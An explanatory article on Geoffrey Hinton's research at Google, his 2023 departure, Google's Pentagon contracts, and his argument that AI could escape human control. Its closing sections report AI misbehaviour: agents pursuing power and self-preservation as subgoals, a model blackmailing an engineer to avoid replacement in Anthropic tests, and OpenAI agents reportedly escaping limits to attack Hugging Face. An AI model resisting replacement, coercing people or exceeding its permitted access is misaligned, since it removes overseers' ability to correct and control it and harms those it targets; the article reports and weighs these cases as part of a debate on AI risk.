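# Geoffrey Hinton at Google and his 2023 departure to warn about AI

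## Hinton's work at Google, 2013 to 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence. He worked half-time at Google from 2013 until the spring of 2023, when he left and began warning the public that AI could escape human control. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Nobel organisation's page *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) credits him with the Boltzmann machine, a learning method from the 1980s. Hinton called it "a great idea that never worked that well" in a 2024 University of Edinburgh interview.

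A neural network is a program made of simple connected units loosely modeled on brain cells. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned. Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces an output for an example, and backpropagation works back from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight is then adjusted slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over millions of examples.

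Hinton was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation. According to his University of Toronto biography, he was also the first to use it to learn word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use such lists. They learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text.

Neural networks were an unpopular line of work for most of Hinton's career. When he arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, nearly everyone there thought that intelligence came from manipulating symbols by rules, and his supervisor kept urging him to give up neural networks. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewers that he used to ask for another six months, and that it was lucky he had not said it would take 50 years.

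### AlexNet and the auction

In 2012, two of Hinton's graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with him to build an image-recognition network, soon known as AlexNet. They entered it in the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each picture. AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained the network on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Hinton and the Google engineer Jeff Dean.

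Any company that processed pictures, speech or text could see a use for the method, but very few people knew how to make it work. Two other Hinton students had shown in 2009 that neural networks could slightly outperform the established technology at one stage of speech recognition, and by 2012 Google had already put the technique into Android phones.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever incorporated that year as DNNresearch, a company with three people and no products. They did so partly for money, because a buyer pays an acquisition price for a company and only a salary for an employee, and, as TeamDay quotes Hinton, "one's 10 times bigger than the other". In December they auctioned the company from a casino at Lake Tahoe, where the field's main annual conference was meeting. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, according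 to VentureBeat's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who warned of X-risk, wins Nobel Prize* (2024), which draws on the journalist Cade Metz's 2021 account in Wired. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google, although the price could have gone higher. By Metz's account, Hinton and his students cared more about finding the right home for their research than about getting the highest price.

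The University of Toronto's March 2013 announcement, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), omits the price. Metz reported the figure years later, and Hackford (2021) repeats it in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* from an event about Metz's book. She says bluntly, and probably fairly, that Google paid the money for Hinton and two colleagues.

### A research post

Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton, under the deal, divided his time between the university and the company. He worked from Google's Toronto office and spent several months a year at its headquarters in California. Google also agreed to support his graduate students while leaving them free to choose their research.

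Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, recalls that Hinton joined Google as a "64-year-old intern" under Dean's supervision. Hinton turned 65 in December 2012, so the internship must have come before the sale.

Hinton's team was Google Brain, the deep learning research group that Dean had helped to found in 2011 and led through its early years. Hinton became a vice president and engineering fellow, a title that reflected his standing as a researcher. He had inside knowledge of the technology, but other people decided what Google built with it and when to release it. In April 2023, the month he left, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. The announcement, which does not mention Hinton, made Demis Hassabis of DeepMind head of the combined unit and Dean Google's chief scientist.

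### Distillation

Google's merger announcement listed distillation, which trains a small neural network to imitate a larger system, among the two teams' achievements of the previous decade. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) because the most accurate system, often a very large network or several networks whose answers are averaged, may be too slow and need too much computation to serve a large number of users.

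A network that classifies pictures ends by giving each possible answer a score, $z_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a BMW and gives scores of 5 to "BMW", 3 to "garbage truck" and 0 to "carrot":

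| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

(The middle column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

An ordinary training label contains only the right answer, "BMW". The big network's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. At a temperature of 1, much of this extra information hardly affects training, because the probabilities of wrong answers are often so close to zero. In the paper's example, a network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those ratios show which 2s look more like 3s and which look more like 7s. Raising the temperature makes the tiny probabilities large enough for the small network to learn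 from.

In distillation, the large network processes the training examples at a high temperature, and the small network learns to match the resulting probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the small network runs at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues found that it helps to train on the correct labels too, usually with a lower weight. Since the training signal from the soft probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, they multiplied it by $T^2$ to keep the two parts in balance. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had earlier trained small models to match a large model's raw scores, which the paper shows is equivalent to distillation at a very high temperature.

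The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against memorising its training data, while the large one had several. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected a single number that biased the small network against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network produced for other digits.

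The method also worked on a commercial problem. Using a slightly outdated version of the speech model in Android voice search, the team trained ten networks and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single distilled network reached 60.8%. The word error rate fell slightly, from 10.9% to 10.7%, for both the averaged predictions and the distilled network.

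Distillation has since become routine. Google used it to train its Gemma 3 models, released in March 2025. Two months earlier, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had made small reasoning models by training existing ones on text written by its large R1 model. This is a looser form of distillation, in which the small model learns to copy the large model's answers instead of its probabilities. Developers in 2026 still use both forms to make cheaper versions of large models.

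### Capsules and the forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's other projects at Google were less successful, and some aimed to replace the methods that had made him famous. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton tried to fix the trouble that standard image networks have recognising an object from a new angle. A capsule is a group of units whose combined activity represents one thing in the picture. The strength of the activity represents the probability that the thing is there, and its pattern represents properties such as position and tilt. Capsules for parts predict what the whole should look like, and the network strengthens the connections where the predictions agree.

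The capsule network did very well on digits, with an error rate of 0.25% compared with 0.39% for a standard network with more than four times as many weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with varied backgrounds, its error rate was 10.6%, about the same as early results from standard networks. Hinton and his co-authors thought that capsules needed "a lot more small insights" to overtake a mature technology. Researchers did not find those insights, and standard designs remained the usual choice.

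In December 2022, Hinton published the forward-forward algorithm as an alternative to backpropagation. His aim had always been partly to explain how the brain learns, and backpropagation is an awkward explanation because it has to store the activity of every layer and then send error signals backwards through the whole network.

Forward-forward makes two forward passes instead. The first uses real data, such as a picture of a digit with its correct label attached. The second uses false data, such as the same picture with a wrong label. Each layer computes its own "goodness", in the original version the sum of its units' squared activities, and adjusts its weights to push that number above a threshold for real data and below it for false data. In the notation of Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, each layer minimises

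$$-\log \sigma\big(G(x^+)-\theta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\theta-G(x^-)\big)$$

where $G$ is the goodness, $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the real and false examples, $\theta$ is the threshold and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. No error signal ever passes from one layer to another.

Hinton reported an error rate of 1.37% on MNIST, close to what a plain network gets with backpropagation, and 41% on CIFAR-10. *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) lists both figures alongside the higher error rates from an attempt to reproduce them, 2.02% and 46.03%. The method also doesn't save time or energy on ordinary computers. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) tested it on the simple networks that suit it best. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of backpropagation's, but training took four to seven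 times as long and used four to six times as much energy.

The gap widens in deeper networks, and Wu and colleagues offer two reasons. First, all the layers change at once, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. Second, deeper layers respond more similarly to different inputs, until extra layers add almost nothing. The first argument is less complete because their theorem puts an upper limit on the leftover error but does not prove that there must be any. In their experiments, though, the error falls quickly and then levels off.

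### Mortal computation

Hinton had analog hardware in mind for the forward-forward algorithm. Digital computers use a great deal of energy to make every chip behave identically. Analog hardware could use the physics of the device to calculate directly, which might take far less power, but no two analog devices are quite the same. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a learning algorithm can work around the quirks of its own device, but what it learns then fits only that device. Backpropagation is poorly suited to such hardware because, unlike forward-forward, it needs an exact model of what the forward pass computed.

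Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for cases where what a machine has learned is useful only on that one piece of hardware, so that "it dies with the hardware". An ordinary program is immortal because its weights will run on any suitable computer. Kleiner (2024) notes in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that nobody has yet defined mortal computation except by contrast with immortal computation. He defines a computation as immortal if it consists entirely of standard operations that a whole class of machines can perform, and as mortal otherwise, which makes brains mortal computers by his definition.

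Mortal machines cannot share weights, because one machine's weights do not work in another. The 2015 distillation paper shows how useful sharing can be. It describes a Google image model that trained for about six months on 100 million pictures, with many copies running at once. Each copy worked through different pictures and sent its corrections to a central store, which sent back new weights that reflected what all the copies had learned. Mortal machines would have to teach each other by example, as in distillation, which is slower and loses some of the knowledge. Hinton had been looking for a cheaper and more brain-like way to compute, but by early 2023 the comparison had led him to suspect that digital minds were better.

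## Why he left in May 2023 and how Google answered

Hinton was 75 when he gave Google notice in April 2023. On Thursday, 27 April, he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, but he would not disclose the details, according to VentureBeat. CNN reported that he left the same week.

The public learned of Hinton's departure on Monday, 1 May, from a New York Times interview by Cade Metz. Hinton also spoke to the BBC that day and corrected the Times on Twitter. MIT Technology Review published an interview on Tuesday, and on Wednesday he spoke at its conference, EmTech Digital. MIT Sloan reported that he told the audience, "I'm sounding the alarm." Interviews with the Guardian and PBS followed within days.

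Hinton had not signed either of that spring's two open letters on AI risk. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Soon afterwards, current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, published a milder warning. According to the Times, Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He also had doubts about a pause. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), he said AI would do more good than harm in the shorter term and that China would take a big lead if American developers stopped. Yet he told the Times that companies should not scale up the technology further until they knew whether they could control it, which is close to what the March letter asked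 for.

### His reasons for leaving

Many early reports presented the resignation as a protest. VentureBeat's headline attributed it to ethical fears, and Fortune (2023) carried a report that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". Hinton thought the Times had gone further and implied that he left to criticise Google.

That reading is plausible, since someone who holds back criticism until he has quit presumably has some to make. Hinton told the Spectator, in an interview that began ten minutes after the Times story appeared, that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself, even if nobody tells him to (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). He also had reservations about Google as a business. He told the Guardian that it was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect "in the context of a capitalist system", but added that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders,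 which was "a very different thing" from serving everyone (Royle, 2023, *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*).

But nobody has produced evidence of a quarrel between Hinton and Google. He named no decision by the company that had driven him out, and he rejected Metz's version within hours. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) printed his tweet in full. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google "has acted very responsibly".

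This account explains why Hinton would want to leave even though he could already speak publicly. In March, while still a Google vice president, he had told CBS that people needed to think hard about how to control AI that could improve itself. But a warning about AI from a Google vice president is also news about Google, whatever he intends. He also told the BBC that he wanted to say good things about Google, and that they would be "more credible" once he no longer worked there.

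In June 2025 he gave a more ordinary explanation on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. He said he left mainly because of his age. He wanted to retire, and he was making more mistakes when he programmed (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). His wish to speak freely at the MIT Technology Review conference determined only "the precise timing". He said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety in any way he liked. He accepted that he could have spoken out from inside, but it felt wrong to say things that might damage his employer.

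This version deserves some weight because it is less flattering than a resignation on principle, and it fits the date he left, in the week before the conference. He could also afford to leave. He told the podcast that he had sold himself to a big company to secure the future of a son with learning difficulties, which he thought would take several million dollars. He said that after ten years at Google, his children had enough money.

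| Date and place | Reasons he gave |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2023, Twitter | To discuss the dangers without weighing the effect on Google |
| 1 May 2023, BBC | Age; more credible praise for Google; freedom to speak |
| 1 May 2023, Spectator | Age and harder technical work; more credible praise for Google; an end to self-censorship |
| June 2025, The Diary of a CEO | Mainly age; freedom to speak explained the timing |

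The tweet and the podcast differ if each is read as a full explanation, but Hinton had already given the retirement motive in 2023. In an early version of the BBC story, republished by RNZ (2023), he named age first among "several other reasons", and he named it first to Lazarus too. On Twitter he was correcting one claim, about criticising Google, and did not need to list every reason. He did not rank his reasons in 2023, when he called them "complicated", but two years later he said which had mattered most.

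The accounts are therefore compatible, although Hinton may have simplified events in memory by the time he gave the later one. He would probably have left Google soon anyway. His alarm about AI explains why he left that spring, and why he announced it in a newspaper interview instead of retiring quietly.

### Regret about his life's work

The headlines also simplified Hinton's regret. He had told the Times that a part of him regretted the work to which he had devoted his life. DeepLearning.AI's *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* (2023) kept that qualification, but Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reported only that Hinton regretted the work. Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

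He expressed less remorse than the headlines suggested. He told Lazarus the same day, "I don't really have regrets." He said that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. The decision to work on AI might have turned out to be unfortunate, but he thought it had been wise at the time. In 2025 he told the podcast that the danger "takes the edge off" his life's work and makes him sad. He does not feel particularly guilty about research he did 40 years ago, when nobody expected progress to be so fast, but he feels a duty to talk about the risks now.

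### Google's reply

Google answered through Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. Demis Hassabis headed Google DeepMind, though some reports gave Dean that title. Prakash has the fullest text of Dean's three-sentence statement. Dean credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs" and thanked him for "his decade of contributions at Google". He said that Google, "one of the first companies to publish A.I. principles", remained committed to a responsible approach and was "continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly".

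Dean's statement was courteous and consistent with Hinton's account of a friendly parting. Dean did not say whether he shared Hinton's fear that AI could escape human control, and his phrase "emerging risks" could cover anything from fake pictures to human extinction. He also did not say what Google would do if understanding the risks took longer than building the products, which was the situation that worried Hinton. Google did not answer that question elsewhere in its response, though a short press statement about a departing colleague may be the wrong place to do so.

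Press reports from that week include no comment from Pichai on the resignation. In an interview broadcast in April, he had called AI more profound than fire or electricity. Hinton himself said that Google had offered to let him stay and work on safety, which is the detail most favourable to the company.

### Was Google a responsible steward?

Hinton praised Google mainly for keeping its chatbots from the public, and told Lazarus that it had built them well before ChatGPT. He said that once OpenAI gave its technology to Microsoft, which had paid for the computing, Google "had to put these things out there". Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Google opened its own, Bard, to the public the following month.

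Google did hold back, but caution about AI may not have been its only motive. Hinton said on the podcast that Google was possibly worried about its reputation, whereas OpenAI had none to lose. His interviewer added that chatbots threatened Google's search business. Hinton said a company can hold back only while it is the leader. Google's caution therefore lasted until a competitor made it bad for business. Hinton qualified his praise when he told Lazarus that the company had been responsible "so far".

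Google later weakened the AI Principles that Dean had cited. It wrote them in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In them, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted.

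Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, defended the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies could not assume their values would win. He said the principles had not changed, because Google had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, replies that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that people cannot talk themselves out of it later. Turner is right on this point, because Google had listed things it would not do and then deleted the list.

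Hinton had left the United States in the 1980s partly because the military funded so much AI research there. In an April 2025 interview, he said he was "very disappointed", especially because he knew that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, disliked military uses of AI. He had no inside information, but he guessed that Google feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons.

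In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Both agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes legal experts who consider the limits unenforceable and the terms looser than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had published less of its contract.

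Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. It had some reason to feel it had little choice. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February, after an internal ethics review. The Next Web thought Google was distinguishing between building particular weapons and selling general access to AI, but doubted that the distinction mattered much on classified networks. Google cannot easily weigh benefits against harms there if it does not know how the military is using its models.

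Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement, and the number later reached about a thousand. A staff revolt in 2018 had persuaded Google to let the Maven contract lapse, but this time the company went ahead, and some of the objectors left. Turner, a research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The Israeli news site ynet described a group of resignations, with more under way. Employees feared that open criticism would damage their careers, according to *Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest* (Wolman, 2026). The pressure Hinton had described was milder and came from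 his own sense of loyalty.

This shows that Hinton's praise for Google was a poor guide to what the company would do next, and that his remark about shareholders was a better one. It doesn't refute what he said in 2023 about unreleased chatbots, and military contracts are a separate matter from whether AI will escape control. His own view of military AI has also shifted. In June 2026 he told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had made the question "more complicated than I used to think", according to *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026). His disappointment over the weapons pledge therefore doesn't prove that he would condemn every part of the Pentagon agreement.

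Dean's position was more awkward because he had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and, in March 2026, a legal brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner believes Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave, but Turner infers this from the outcome and cannot know what Dean said in private.

Dean left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, who wrote the distillation paper with him and Hinton. Google is an investor. Dean said he left because his own company could make scientific decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) does not connect Dean's departure with the Pentagon agreement.

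## Hinton's argument that AI could escape human control, and the objections

Many of Hinton's warnings since 2023 concern misuse. He expects people to use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and new weapons. In his May 2023 talk at EmTech Digital he spoke of "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He also expects AI to take jobs, even if nobody misuses it. He told a United Nations summit in July 2025 that people moved to intellectual work when machines replaced physical strength, and asked what they would have left once machines replaced intellectual work too (transcript in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025).

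Hinton's existential warning would hold even if everyone who used AI meant well. He fears that AI systems will become more intelligent than people, find that control helps them finish the tasks people give them, and take control. This risk also needs different remedies from misuse. Hinton recommends that companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences, but that would do little about an AI system that seeks control on its own. A rise in AI-assisted crime also does not show that such a system is coming.

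### Why digital minds might surpass ours

Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he changed his mind in early 2023 for two reasons. Through his work on mortal computation, he had noticed how much digital computers gain from running identical copies of a network. Language models had also become much better than he expected. Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had treated as a test of real understanding. GPT-4 seemed to know perhaps a thousand times as much as any person, although he estimated that such models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's.

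The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A language model trains on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may explain its broader knowledge. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that amount of language.

The argument about copies is stronger. Google's image model had already shown that copies of a network can pool what they learn. In the simplest version, $K$ copies start with the same weights, $w$, and backpropagation gives each copy a gradient, $g_k$, which lists how the error on its own data changes with each weight. The copies average their gradients and all make the same adjustment:

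$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The copies stay identical. If the batches are equal in size, the average is exactly the gradient that one network would have calculated from all the data.

People cannot average their brains. On The Diary of a CEO, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second, while copies of a network exchange trillions. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits, or 160 billion of his sentences. But the count exaggerates the gap, because many of those bits are redundant and listeners use everything they already know to interpret a sentence.

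Weight sharing is the best-supported part of Hinton's case, because developers train large models in this way every day. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said at EmTech, but this sharing mostly happens during training. A chatbot in use generally keeps the same weights until its developer trains a new version. Sharing also explains how a system could know far more than a person, but it does not prove that the system will plan or reason better.

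Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Hinton at the 2025 summit, pressed him on that gap. Apple researchers had just published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models solved easy logic puzzles but failed completely as the puzzles grew harder. Hinton replied that a person who gives up on a very hard problem is bad at reasoning but can still reason. Models have since solved much harder problems than Apple's puzzles, so his reply now looks stronger than the paper's conclusion.

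### Subgoals and control

To be useful, an AI agent has to break a task into subgoals. In Hinton's example, someone traveling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task, and he thinks a capable agent will discover them without being told. One is to gain more power. Another is to stay in operation, since an agent cannot finish its work if it is switched off. Hinton first called this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

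In September 2026 Hinton gave The Atlantic the example, recounted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), of someone asking an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system decides that the best way is to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that getting rid of them is probably not what they meant.

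Greater intelligence would fix the misunderstanding in the example, but Hinton worries that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said of current systems. He added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". Humanity could therefore lose control but survive, an outcome his estimates of extinction don't include.

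Finally, he argues that people could not take control back. He knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He told the BBC in December 2024 that people would be like three-year-olds compared with advanced AI, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). In October 2026 he compared people to rats, which cannot understand prime numbers, as ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reported from Tenerife. He thinks keeping AI away from machinery would not help much, because a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could persuade people to act for it.

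This step rests on analogy. People can design AI, choose what it learns, switch it off and use one system to watch another, whereas rats never had such control over people. The persuasive ability Hinton describes would weaken these advantages without removing them. Their value depends on how large the gap in intelligence becomes and how quickly it opens.

### His estimates

Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away or more. That same week he wrote on Twitter that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". By September 2026 his estimate was perhaps ten years or less. He gave it on the BBC's Newsnight, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which was following a Business Insider report. The site describes this as the time in which a catastrophe could happen, but the earlier figures match those he had given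 for smarter-than-human AI, so he may have been estimating when that technology would arrive.

He gives the chance of extinction separately:

| Date and place | Chance of extinction | Time span | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, BBC radio | 10 to 20% | 30 years | 0.4 to 0.7% |
| July 2025, UN summit | About 20% | 20 years | 1.1% |
| September 2026, Newsnight | About 10% | Perhaps 10 years | 1.0% |
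| October 2026, El País headline | 1% | None given | Unknown |

The last column gives the yearly risk if it is spread evenly over the period, calculated as $1-(1-p)^{1/n}$ for a chance $p$ over $n$ years. Hinton has never claimed that the risk is even, and he did not tie the Newsnight figure firmly to ten years. Still, a fall from 20% to 10% need not mean that he had become calmer, because 10% over half as many years is nearly the same yearly risk.

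Alpañés (2026) interviewed Hinton for El País at the Tenerife festival in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, and the headline quotes him as saying that he is not a doomer and thinks "there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". The newspaper's Spanish headline has the same number, so the English edition did not introduce it. Six weeks earlier, Hinton had said on Newsnight that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. The discrepancy is unexplained, and it is weak evidence that he changed his mind, especially as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) appeared on the same day as the El País interview. In November, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton was warning Channel 4 News of an AI "Chernobyl".

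When Thompson put the 20% figure to him, Hinton answered, "More or less, yes," and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

### Huang and the radiologists

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks such figures should not be published. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. He called the 10 to 20% estimate "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

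The prediction Hinton's critics cite most often is from 2016, when he told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The profession has grown instead. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

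Hinton said at the 2025 summit that he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", and partly blamed the conservatism of medicine. A factor of three would move the date to about 2031. He also told the Times that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill offers a better explanation in The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026). Hinton understood image recognition but not radiologists' work, much of which isn't interpreting images. Cantrill thinks Hinton is exceeding his expertise again when he talks about extinction. This criticism has some merit. Hinton knows as much as anyone about how networks learn and share weights, but the chance of extinction also depends on how governments, companies and armies respond, and he has no special knowledge of them.

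Huang's "all" is nevertheless wrong. Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work while most of his field disagreed. He overestimated how soon AI would replace radiologists, but AI in general advanced much faster than he expected, so his record does not show a consistent habit of exaggeration. He told the Guardian in October 2026 that people had recently dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

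Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang said "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. That is a stronger claim than Hinton's, and Huang has no better way of measuring the risk. He also has more to lose if AI development slows, since Nvidia sells the chips, though this does not make him wrong. The two men's views on unsafe products are closer than they sound. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang told Klein that laboratories that cannot control their models should not ship them, and that he supported outside auditors.

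Hinton told Huang that he was pointing out a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". The comparison shows that an unlikely risk can justify caution, and it would work just as well at 1%. It is less helpful in explaining where the number comes from, since a mechanic who has inspected the bus has grounds for saying 10%, while Hinton is guessing about a machine that nobody has built. People who stay off a bus also give up little, whereas avoiding advanced AI could mean giving up the medical treatments that Hinton himself expects from it.

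Other researchers' guesses are similar to his but no more precise. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Respondents who were asked specifically about this happening through a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The answers are therefore reasonable evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but poor evidence for whether the chance is closer to 5% or 20%.

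### LeCun and the origin of goals

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, objects to the argument itself. Thompson, who interviewed LeCun the day before he spoke to Hinton, summarised LeCun's view that language models cannot become powerful enough to be a serious threat because they learn mostly from text, have no proper model of the world and cannot plan. By Thompson's account, LeCun also thinks they are unlikely to turn against people, because somebody would have to design the bad intention into them.

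LeCun told Time magazine in 2024 that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system will want to take control. He said this is false even of people, since the smartest people are seldom in charge. In his view, the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and machines will not have it unless we build it in.

Hinton agrees that machines have no inherited wish to dominate, but he argues that an agent would seek control because control is useful, whatever its final goal. LeCun's point about clever people who work for less clever bosses does not fully answer this, because those people have limited power and many reasons to cooperate. It does show that intelligence alone is not enough to predict a struggle for control. A system that had limited goals or gave great weight to human instructions might have little use for more power.

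In 2025, Hinton addressed whether language models are a dead end, saying they were getting better at reasoning and at modelling the world. Their progress since then supports his view. LeCun could still be right that superintelligence needs a different design, but the danger would remain if someone built that design.

Experiments can help test whether harmful subgoals arise without anyone designing them. Hinton's favourite evidence is a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model the role of an assistant at a fictional firm, along with emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic later tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations, and models from every developer attempted blackmail.

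Nobody had trained the models to do this, which counts against LeCun's claim that bad intentions have to be designed in. But the researchers had designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious move. The models may also have been imitating the many stories in which a machine resists being switched off, rather than reasoning that survival was useful. Hinton combines the two explanations, saying that the model learned the behaviour from internet text and also that it had goals to protect. More careful training could remove imitation more easily than it could remove a strategy that helps an agent succeed.

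In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the company's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack is stronger evidence than the blackmail tests because it was real. It supports Hinton's claim that agents can adopt harmful means to an end, though it falls far short of an attempt to take lasting control from people.

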